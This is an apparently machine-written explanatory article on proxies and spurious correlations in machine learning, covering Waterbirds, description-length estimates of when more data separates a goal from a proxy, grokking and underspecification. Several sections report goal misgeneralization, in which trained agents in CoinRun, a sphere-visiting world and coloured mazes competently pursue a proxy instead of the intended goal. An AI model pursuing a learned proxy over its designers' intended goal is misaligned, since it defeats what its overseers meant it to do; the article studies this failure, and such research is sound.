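# Perfectly and imperfectly correlated proxies, and when more data from the same distribution helps

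## Goals, proxies and data from the same distribution

In machine learning, a proxy is a rule that gives the same answers as the rule the designers want on all or most of the training examples, but not on every possible input. For example, suppose the designers want a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, and landbirds. Most of the waterbirds in their collection have water behind them, and most of the landbirds have trees. A program that responds only to the background therefore gets most of the photographs right. Whether more photographs of the same kind would help depends on whether any of them show a bird against the other background, such as a gull in a forest.

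### The birds and their backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built such a collection, called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of either forests or oceans and lakes. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear against their usual background and 5% against the other one. Only 56 of the set's 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

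The Waterbirds dataset illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The training distribution is the process that generates the training data. In Waterbirds, this process picks a bird and then picks a background at fixed odds of 95 to 5. Same-distribution data comes from running the process again with new birds and the same odds. The intended goal is to label the picture by the bird, and the proxy is to label it by the background. A contradicting example is a training case on which the two give different answers, such as a pelican in a bamboo forest. Waterbirds contains about 240 of these, 5% of the total. Researchers usually sort such a dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and background, and call the groups that break the usual pairing minority groups.

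Most classifiers are trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which adjusts the model to minimise its average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) over the training set. Every image counts equally in that average, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry little more than 1% of the weight.

When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in this way, it classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. Researchers use this second figure, the worst-group accuracy, to detect reliance on a proxy that the average conceals. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and zero in both minority groups, while one that used only the bird would score 100% in every group. Both of the network's scores fall between these extremes, which suggests that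 it had learned a good deal about birds but still relied on the background.

When two rules fit the training data equally well, the one the model learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever besides that data makes it prefer one solution over another. The network's architecture contributes to this bias, and so does any earlier training. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a tendency of deep networks to favor simpler patterns, such as a background, over more intricate ones, such as an object's shape, even when both predict the label equally well. It also lists the names under which researchers have studied spurious correlations, including shortcuts, dataset bias, simplicity bias and group robustness.

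Nothing in the pictures makes the background the wrong answer. If the designers had wanted a classifier of habitats, the bird would be the proxy. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers seldom apply the statistical definition of a spurious correlation (correlation without causation) and instead judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it carries over to new data, whether a human would use it and whether it does harm. What counts as the goal or the proxy likewise depends on what somebody intended.

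In systems that act, the same failure is called goal misgeneralization. The system stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world whose task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it was accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, competently avoiding obstacles while its score became increasingly negative. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reported a game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training, instead of to the coin.

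The word "proxy" has a second use in this literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training, from goal misspecification, in which developers give the model a goal that is "an imperfect proxy" for what they want. Misspecification is a fault in the labels or rewards, whereas in the bird example the labels are right and the proxy is a rule the learner picked up.

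### Perfect and imperfect proxies

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, supply an exact measure of how closely a proxy follows the goal. Write g(x) for the answer that the goal gives on an input x, and p(x) for the answer that the proxy gives. The agreement ratio, which they call the spurious ratio, is the probability that the two coincide on an input drawn from a distribution D:

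r = P[ p(x) = g(x) ], with x drawn from D.

A perfect proxy has a ratio of r = 1 on the training distribution, which is a complete spurious correlation. An imperfect proxy has a ratio below 1. The background in Waterbirds, for example, has r = 0.95. With two classes, a ratio of 0.5 means that the proxy carries no information about the goal, and a ratio of 0 means that it always indicates the wrong class. To create a perfect proxy, Benoit and colleagues used images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the training set, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so nobody could tell from the labels whether they referred to the digit or the vehicle.

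The ratio compares two rules, but a learner sees only labels, which contain mistakes. Two more quantities account for this. The contradiction rate, ε, is the share of training cases whose label or reward contradicts the proxy. The goal misfit rate, δ, is the share whose label or reward contradicts the intended goal, through noise, error or missing information. If the labels always follow the goal, δ is zero and ε is 1 − r. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) assumes this case and describes ε as the rate of "bias-conflicting examples", which a learner can use to avoid the spurious feature.

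Suppose instead that annotators mislabel 2% of the Waterbirds images at random, so δ is 0.02. The background rule now fails on the correctly labelled exceptions and the mislabelled ordinary pictures, so ε is 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.068. A mislabelled gull on the sea counts towards both rates but doesn't help separate the two rules, because the goal and the proxy give the same answer and both are marked wrong. With a perfect proxy, every labelling error is of this kind, so ε equals δ.

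These quantities all describe the distribution, and a sample may look different. If a proxy fails once in ten thousand cases, a training set of 5,000 examples has a 61% chance of containing no failures, in which case the proxy would look perfect. With 50,000 examples, that chance drops below 1%, whereas a perfect proxy would show no failures however much data was collected. A sample without failures therefore does not show that a proxy is perfect. The difference matters because collecting more data from the same distribution can help only if the proxy is imperfect.

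Papers do not always keep perfect and imperfect correlations separate. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) examines what happens when the preferred answers in a language model's training data always contain an irrelevant token or pattern and the rejected answers never do, which it correctly calls a perfect correlation. But in its worked example, 90% of the correct answers contain an irrelevant date, and the other 10% contradict the rule that a date means a correct answer.

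### Three meanings of "more data"

Advice to collect more data can mean at least three different things, and they have different effects on a proxy.

The simplest way to add data is to draw more from the same distribution. Another thousand images generated the same way as Waterbirds would include about 50 that contradict the proxy, since ε and δ don't change. The numbers of exceptions and ordinary cases both grow in proportion to the dataset.

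Collecting data from a broader distribution, such as photographs from other places, seasons or sources, raises the contradiction rate only if the link between goal and proxy varies across the new sources. Pictures from zoos, where pelicans stand on lawns, would probably raise it, but pictures from ten more lakes would not. Langosco and colleagues had this problem in their games, for which a program generated a wide variety of new levels. The variety made the agents skilful but did not prevent goal misgeneralization, and the researchers concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

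*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for a simplified setting with normally distributed data. It considers several environments, or sets of data collected under different conditions, and defines a separation parameter γ that measures how differently the environments shift the spurious features. When γ is zero, the right features can be impossible to identify "even with unlimited data". When γ is positive and the shifts are varied enough, the number of samples required scales as 1/γ² in one structured case, so halving γ quadruples the number required. A few diverse environments can therefore help more than many similar ones. Even when γ is large, some spurious directions may barely shift between environments, so new data can expose one proxy but not another.

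Broader data can help even without labels, provided the goal and the proxy sometimes disagree in it. Benoit and colleagues tested methods that train several models to fit the labelled images but disagree on a second, unlabelled set, hoping that one would learn the goal. On the digit-and-vehicle images, one method worked best when the agreement ratio in the unlabelled set was 0, and another when it was 0.5. As the ratio approached 1, the performance of both fell to chance.

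The third possibility is to choose or make examples because they contradict the proxy. Pasting a thousand of the birds onto the opposite background would give a thousand such examples, twenty times as many as the original recipe gives. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, used film reviews that annotators had edited to reverse their verdicts. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews scored 55.3% on edited test reviews, barely above chance. Adding edited reviews to its training data raised that score to 88.7%.

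Part of that gain must arise because the same editing process produced the new training data and the test data. Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses are a fairer test because they come from a different source, and on those the score rose from 82.8% to 87.4%. But in a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding edited examples lowered accuracy on a dataset from other sources. The authors attribute the drop to the unnatural style of the edited sentences.

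### The claim and its scope

The abstract of the same 2020 paper states that the failure caused by spurious correlations "cannot be addressed by simply using more data from the same distribution". The argument, which comes from the study of causation, is that observations from a single biased distribution do not, in general, identify the process that produced them, however many there are. The alternatives are to build assumptions into the model or to use a different type of data. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) make the same point about underspecification, in which several models are equally accurate on the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. They write that the knowledge needed to choose among these models "cannot emerge from simply scaling up data and architectures".

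Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have similarly disagreed about whether scale corrects wrongly learned goals. Pessimists hold that a model trained on a fixed dataset will learn mistaken causal relationships, because hidden causes can make a proxy the better predictor at any scale. Optimists answer that a model that has to compress ever more data will discard shallow patterns, and that human writing already contains many explanations of what causes what.

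The claim that more data from the same distribution does not help a model learn the goal instead of a proxy is true in general only for perfect proxies. If goal and proxy agree with probability 1 on the training distribution, they incur the same loss on every sample of any size, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) cannot distinguish them. A larger dataset might still change which one the model learns through some quirk of training, but it contains no evidence favouring the goal.

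The claim needs conditions when the proxy is imperfect. A Waterbirds set a thousand times larger would contain about 240,000 images whose background contradicts the label, including 56,000 of waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get all of them wrong, and a learner could in principle learn from those errors. The proxies in the 2020 experiments were also imperfect. In one task, answering questions about images, the shortcut was to guess the answer from the first few words of the question, which make some answers more likely but don't determine the right one.

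Added data should favour the goal if the labels contradict the proxy more often than they contradict the goal (ε > δ), if there are enough contradicting examples, and if the model can represent the goal. The learner must also change its general rule in response to the exceptions, rather than memorise them and treat new cases as before. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified every training image correctly, including all the birds on the wrong background, but misclassified two in five new images from its worst group.

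## How many examples it takes to separate a goal from a proxy

The number of examples needed to favour the goal over the proxy depends mainly on how often the proxy fails and how much harder the goal is to learn. A short calculation combines these two factors for an idealised learner that draws its examples independently, considers only the goal and the proxy, and always adopts whichever gives the shorter explanation of the data. Real networks differ from this learner in several ways, but researchers have tested versions of the calculation on small networks.

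### The first contradiction

If a share ε of cases contradict the proxy, a training set of n examples contains εn contradictions on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − ε)^n, which for small ε is close to e^(−εn). Suppose the labels are correct and the proxy fails once in 100,000 cases. A set of 100,000 examples then contains one contradiction on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. With a million examples, the average rises to ten and the chance of none falls to about 0.005%.

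Setting the same formula, e^(−εn), to 5% gives ε ≈ 3/n, so someone who checks n examples and finds no contradiction can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For a million examples, that bound is three in a million. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, their absence does not show that the drug is free of them.

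The rule applies to subgroups too, but the bound is much looser. If only 3,000 of a million photographs show snow, the proxy could still fail in up to one in a thousand snowy scenes, even if it never fails in the sample. The bound also assumes that the examples are independent, so a thousand frames from one video count as far fewer than a thousand examples.

### The odds between two rules

One example that contradicts the proxy proves that the proxy and the labels differ, but it may not change what a learner does. Bayes' rule describes how much each example should count. The learner starts with some odds of the goal against the proxy, which represent its inductive bias. Each example multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed label under the goal divided by its probability under the proxy.

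A perfect proxy makes the same prediction as the goal every time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every example. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the goal, they are still 1,000 to 1 against it after a billion examples.

Suppose the proxy is imperfect and both rules allow a 1% chance that a label is wrong. A label that contradicts only the proxy has a probability of 0.99 under the goal and 0.01 under the proxy, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 99. Two such examples turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against the goal into nearly 10 to 1 in its favour. A label that contradicts only the goal divides the odds by 99, and one that contradicts both leaves them unchanged. Over n examples, the odds are therefore multiplied by a net (ε − δ)n factors of 99 on average.

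This treats each rule as a single fixed hypothesis. In a neural network, many settings of the weights implement the same rule, and singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, accounts for how many. Its measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, is roughly the number of parameters that must be set precisely to implement a solution. According to *Patterning* (2026), when two solutions fit equally well, the preference between them depends on the difference in this coefficient multiplied by log n, where n is the number of examples. If the difference is 1, going from a thousand examples to a million multiplies the odds in favour of the simpler solution by a thousand. So more data can shift the odds even when the proxy is perfect, but it shifts them towards the simpler rule, whether or not that rule is the goal.

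### The cost of exceptions

The minimum description length principle turns the comparison into a count of bits. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain it with two people who hold copies of the same table of objects. One copy lacks the last column, which gives each object's class, and the other person has to transmit that column in as few bits as possible. If the class depends on the other columns, it is usually cheapest to send a rule and then a list of the objects that break it. The best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest. In the general form that Grünwald gives in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, a learner should choose the hypothesis H that minimises

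L(H) + L(data | H),

the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data when described with its help. Quinlan and Rivest point out that this is also a Bayesian calculation, in which longer rules have lower prior probabilities and the shortest message identifies the most probable rule.

Now let the goal take D more bits to describe than the proxy, and let each exception cost c bits. Leaving out what the two messages share, the proxy's message has a length of cεn bits, for its εn exceptions. The goal's message has a length of D + cδn. The goal becomes the cheaper explanation once n exceeds

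n* = D / (c(ε − δ)),

provided that ε is greater than δ. If it isn't, the goal never becomes cheaper.

Suppose D = 1,000 and c = 20. Picking out one example from a million takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

| Contradiction rate ε | Goal misfit rate δ | Crossing point n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 50,000 |
| 0.001% | 0 | 5,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 100,000 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

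In the first two cases, the crossing comes after 50 contradictions, because 50 exceptions at 20 bits each use up the 1,000 bits that the proxy saved. If contradictions are a hundred times rarer, the dataset must be a hundred times larger. In the third case, the proxy has 100 exceptions at the crossing and the goal has 50, so the goal's exceptions cancel half of the evidence against the proxy.

These are averages. A sample that should contain 50 contradictions will often contain seven more or fewer, which moves the crossing by about 14%.

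The first contradiction can appear long before the dataset is large enough for the goal to have a shorter total description than the proxy. When ε is 0.001%, a dataset of 300,000 examples has a 95% chance of containing at least one contradiction, but the goal's total description doesn't become shorter until the dataset reaches 5 million. At a million examples, the proxy's ten or so exceptions take only 200 bits to encode, so a learner that minimises description length should keep the proxy and memorise them.

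Counting a fixed 20 bits per exception is a simplification. Quinlan and Rivest's code first gives the number of exceptions and then identifies which set of that size is the right one. Each exception then takes fewer bits when exceptions are more common, about 11 when ε is 0.1% and 18 when it is 0.001%. The first two crossings in the table move to about 88,000 and 5.5 million, the same order of magnitude as before. Under this code, the roughly 240 exceptions in Waterbirds take about 1,400 bits in total. An idealised learner would therefore label Waterbirds images by the bird only if a rule for recognising birds were at most about 1,400 bits longer than a rule for recognising backgrounds.

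D depends on the learner as well as on the rules because, as Grünwald warns, a hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. For neural networks, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that encoding the weights requires choosing a numerical precision, and that this choice changes the balance between the two terms.

They use an alternative called prequential coding, which never encodes the weights. It trains the network on the labels transmitted so far, uses it to predict the next batch, and encodes each label with more bits the lower the probability the network assigned to it. The labels take fewer bits as the network learns. The regret is the total number of bits minus the number the fully trained network would have needed for the same labels, so it measures the extra bits needed because the network was still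 learning. Yang and colleagues prove that, when a network fits its training data almost exactly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its weights. By this measure, a rule is simple if the learner picks it up from few examples.

### Three regimes

The total number of bits each rule requires grows linearly with the number of examples. The goal's total starts D bits above the proxy's and grows by cδ with each example, while the proxy's grows by cε.

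When ε and δ are both zero, the lines are flat and the goal takes D more bits than the proxy at every dataset size. Label noise does not change this gap for a perfect proxy, because it raises both lines at the same rate. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that when the data fit both rules equally well, even the random seed can determine which one a network learns.

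When ε is greater than δ, the proxy's line is steeper and the two lines eventually cross. Where they cross depends more on the difference between the rates than on the number of contradictions. With the values used above, a contradiction rate of 1% and a goal misfit rate of 0.99% put the crossing at 500,000 examples, ten times as many as with a contradiction rate of 0.1% and perfect labels.

When ε is at most δ, more data never closes the proxy's lead, and when ε is strictly less than δ, each new example widens it on average. This can happen when the proxy carries information about the labels that the goal lacks, a case D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure.

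All of this assumes that the goal is more complex than the proxy. If the goal is simpler, D is negative and the learner starts with the goal. It keeps the goal if the proxy is perfect, but eventually switches if the proxy fits the labels better than the goal does. For example, if the goal is simpler by 1,000 bits, δ is 0.1% and ε is 0.05%, the learner switches to the proxy at 100,000 examples, so a smaller dataset would have been safer.

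### Tests of the crossing

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks switch rules at the number of examples this kind of calculation predicts. The networks classified handwritten digits as either below five or at least five. In one version, the digit determined every label and its colour agreed with the label in 75% of the images, so colour was an imperfect proxy with ε = 25% and δ = 0.

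Marty and colleagues estimated how many bits it takes to encode each rule by training networks on versions of the data in which only one feature was informative and applying prequential coding. Adding the bits needed to encode each rule's remaining errors let them predict the crossing, the dataset size at which networks would switch rules. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled the colours or the digit shapes in the test images to see which feature the networks' accuracy depended on. The networks relied on colour with little data and on shape with more. Across all the configurations tested, including some in which the complex rule was the unreliable one, the predicted and observed crossings had a correlation of 0.976. When colour was less reliable, the networks switched to shape with less data, as the formula implies.

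The switch was gradual, however, and near the crossing the networks used both features. The networks were also small, the task was simple, and the lowest nonzero contradiction rate listed was 2%, so applying the result to a proxy that fails once in 100,000 cases is a long extrapolation.

Evidence may also build up more slowly than the formula assumes. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers, the type of network behind current language models, infer a task from examples in their input. In one setting, the model saw a series of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns and had to predict the next ball. It could memorise the urns used in training, or estimate the proportions from the balls it had just seen, which would also work for a new urn. Memorising was more complex but fitted the training data better.

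Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the odds between the two strategies from the difference in loss and the difference in complexity, as above, but let the evidence grow in proportion to N^(1−α) instead of N, where N is the number of training steps. The crossing then comes at

N* = (complexity gap / (γ × loss gap))^(1/(1−α)),

where γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. When α is zero, this has the same form as n*. If α were 0.5, halving the loss gap would quadruple the crossing point, not double it. With only three fitted constants, the calculated odds had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with which strategy the transformers' predictions resembled in three tasks. The models moved from the general strategy to the memorised one as training went on, which is what the calculation predicts when the general rule is simpler but fits less well.

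Singular learning theory gives another version, in which the complexity penalty grows with the logarithm of n. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), the simple, inaccurate solution is preferred until log(n)/n falls below the ratio of the loss gap to the complexity gap. Since n grows faster than its logarithm, the accurate solution is still preferred eventually, but only after more examples than a fixed penalty would require.

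### Critical dataset size

The best-known crossing of this kind, between a general rule and memorisation of the entire training set, comes from research on grokking. In grokking, a network first fits its training data perfectly but fails on new cases, and it starts to answer them correctly only after much more training.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as a competition inside the network between a mechanism that memorises examples and one that has learned the general rule. They measure efficiency by the size of the weights a mechanism needs to produce confident answers, instead of in bits. They trained their networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the more efficient mechanism. Memorising each additional example requires larger weights, while applying the rule to it does not. At the critical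 dataset size, the two mechanisms are equally efficient. Continued training should favour the general rule on datasets larger than this and memorisation on smaller ones.

Varma and colleagues tested this mainly on addition modulo 113, in which a sum starts again from zero when it reaches 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which have no rule to learn. These networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, whereas networks that had learned the addition rule did not. They also predicted from the theory that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. When they took networks that had learned addition from the full dataset and continued training them on a small subset, accuracy on new sums collapsed. This happened when the subset was smaller than a sharp threshold, and the threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

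In the crossing formula, a memorised table is a proxy that fails on nearly every new example, so its ε is close to 1. A network that uses a rule such as "label by the background" has to memorise only the exceptions to that rule. With D = 1,000 and c = 20, the goal would overtake full memorisation after about 50 examples, but would need 50,000 to overtake a proxy that fails in 0.1% of cases. A dataset can therefore be large enough to stop a network from memorising everything but far too small for the goal to overtake a good proxy.

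Later research has found similar thresholds elsewhere. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) examines small transformers on modular addition and on film and business reviews. In the addition task, the number of training steps needed to generalise fell from 3,500 to 500 as the dataset grew past the critical size. For addition with M possible values, *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves that on the order of M log M of the M² possible sums are enough to learn the general solution, so the share of sums needed falls as M grows.

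More data also seems to speed up the transition to generalisation more than a larger network does. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 41% more data halved the time to generalise on modular arithmetic, while doubling the network's width cut that time by a factor of only 1.2.

The effect of network size on the threshold is less clear. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that larger networks had a smaller critical dataset size on modular addition. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks tended to memorise more, which they attribute to a weaker penalty on complexity. Both findings can be right because the tasks differ, but they suggest that a value of D or c estimated on one network may not hold for a larger one.

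### What the calculation assumes

The first assumption is that the learner can represent the goal. If the inputs lack the necessary information, or the network is too small to use it, more data can at best lead the learner to a closer proxy.

The assumption that each exception adds a fixed amount of complexity is more doubtful. If nearly all the waterbirds on land appeared in bamboo forests, a learner could cover them by adding one clause to its background rule instead of storing each image separately. It would then have a better proxy, not the goal. Because this proxy fails less often, the next crossing would come later. Exceptions without a common pattern can also be easy to store. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed learners trained on labels that mostly followed a rule, with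 the rest random. With enough spare capacity, a learner could recover the rule and memorise the random labels at the same time. If the rule that most labels follow is a proxy, a network might likewise keep the proxy and store the exceptions separately.

Finally, the calculation assumes that training finds the simplest explanation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that some networks with ample capacity to memorise their data generalised immediately instead, so spare capacity alone does not determine what training finds. Even where weight size is the relevant measure of simplicity, Sagawa and colleagues have argued that it can favour a proxy with memorised exceptions. Training may also stop before rare examples that contradict the proxy have much effect, because they add so little to the average loss. In Varma and colleagues' experiments just above the critical dataset size,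 some networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they fully learned the rule.

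## Proxies that never come apart from the goal in training

More data from the same distribution gives a learner no evidence against a perfect proxy, so whether it learns the goal or the proxy depends on its inductive bias and, where that bias is weak, on chance. Researchers have studied this by training systems on data in which the goal and the proxy always agree, then testing them on cases where the two differ.

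### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can produce as many as they like. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so running to the right end was a perfect proxy for getting the coin.

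When the researchers placed the coin randomly in new levels, the agent still navigated them capably, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward, and the two had learned different proxies for reaching the coin. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The actor had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall passable, it went straight through in all 114 trials, even though this meant leaving the spot the critic rated highest.

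In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training (100,000 levels and 200 million steps). The agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels where the coin had been moved. Many of these coins lay on the way to the end of the level, so a baseline that moved or jumped to the right at random got the coin 55.50% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference plausibly comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

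The coin may still have had some influence on the agent. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a different baseline, a policy that treats the coin as invisible, and found that the agent missed the coin less often.

They suggest that this kind of failure requires training levels varied enough for the agent to learn general skills, and a proxy that correlates with the goal in training but not elsewhere. They argue that most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the system's inductive bias favours a proxy. They expect it often will, because a proxy can use simpler features than the goal or provide more frequent rewards.

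### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another of their experiments, the agent had to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. "Go to the yellow object" and "go to the line" described the task equally well. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach it. An obvious explanation is that colour is directly visible in the pixels, while the network has to learn to recognise a shape.

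Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more specific explanation. The game shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem. Training an agent in it took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

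The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and, in this experiment, which training levels the program generates. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now went to the line, while others still went to the gem. Most remained good at getting through the maze.

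The reason seems to be how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone. If it has learned to use green, a green line looks much like the yellow line from training, so the agent appears to be choosing by shape when it is choosing by colour.

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. Roughly half preferred each. The agents' preference between red and green accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between a yellow gem and a red line, which was less than the researchers had expected. A few agents behaved in ways the channels don't readily explain. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly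 preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Such systems are awkward to design because the possible proxies include ones people don't think of. A designer would probably have worried about colour and shape, but few would have thought to test red against green.

### Underspecification

The maze is a small example of underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues looked for in many kinds of model. When models that are equally accurate on the training distribution behave differently outside it, arbitrary details of the training procedure determine which behaviour the user gets.

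Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic in a population of N people. Let S be the number still susceptible, I the number infected, β the rate of transmission and D the average number of days for which a person is infectious. The number infected then changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

Early in the epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to

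dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I.

Early case counts therefore determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 per day with a period of 2 days. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, compared with less than 5% with the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

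More precise counts from the same early weeks would improve the estimate of the growth rate but leave the peak almost entirely undetermined. Counts from later on, when susceptible people begin to run out, and a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would both help determine it.

The researchers found a similar pattern in large networks. They trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

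### Photographs and X-rays without exceptions

Perfect proxies are also easy to construct in ordinary classification. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) took existing datasets and removed every example in which the proxy didn't match the label. For Waterbirds, they removed the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water. They did the same for several pairs of attributes in CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and for MultiNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in MultiNLI tend to contain words such as "never" and "nobody", so a model can use those words as a proxy for contradiction.

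The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data that still contained all the groups. Guessing would score 50%, or 33% on MultiNLI. The last column shows DivDis, the researchers' own method.

| Dataset | Goal | Proxy | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| CelebA | mouth slightly open | lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | "attractive" | smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
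| CelebA | wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | heavy make-up | big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI | relation between sentences | negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

The training labels fit the goal and the proxy equally well in all six cases, yet the results of ordinary training range from 7.0% to 71.9%. The differences must come from how readily the networks learn each feature. They evidently learn backgrounds much more readily than birds, and wavy hair about as readily as cheekbones.

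Sagawa and colleagues' network scored 60.0% in its worst group on the full Waterbirds dataset, which includes about 240 exceptions. The two experiments are not exactly matched, but the gap between 60.0% and 7.0% suggests that those exceptions had an effect. Lee and colleagues also tried two methods that give extra weight to minority examples. Both scored below 50% in the worst group on the stripped version of Waterbirds because it had no minority examples.

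Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, ran a medical experiment with 433 real chest X-rays. In the training and validation images, every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from the front and every healthy patient from the back. The researchers created this pattern by selecting images, without altering the images or diagnoses. The network reached 97.9% accuracy on the validation images, but only 39.6% on 53 test images that broke the pattern.

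A network that used only the direction of the X-ray would have got all 53 wrong, so this one must have learned something about hearts too. But its validation score didn't reveal that it also relied on direction, because held-out data from the same distribution as the training data also lacks images where direction points to the wrong answer. A larger validation set would have made the score more precise without exposing the problem.

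### Hypotheses that disagree

Several methods can recover the goal when a proxy matches it perfectly in training, and all of them use information that the training data lacks. DivDis uses unlabelled examples from a distribution in which the goal and the proxy sometimes differ. For the stripped Waterbirds set, these examples were photographs, some of which showed birds on the wrong background.

The method trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

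- each head's loss on the labelled training data;
- the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's;
- a penalty that stops a head from giving nearly everything the same label.

The researchers penalise mutual information because simply rewarding disagreement could leave both heads using the same feature. One head could rely on the background and the other could give the opposite answer on every unlabelled picture.

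Somebody then has to choose a head. DivDis asks for labels on the unlabelled examples where the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. The default is 16 labels, although a single one was enough on the images that join a digit to a vehicle. Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the number of randomly chosen labels that is sufficient,

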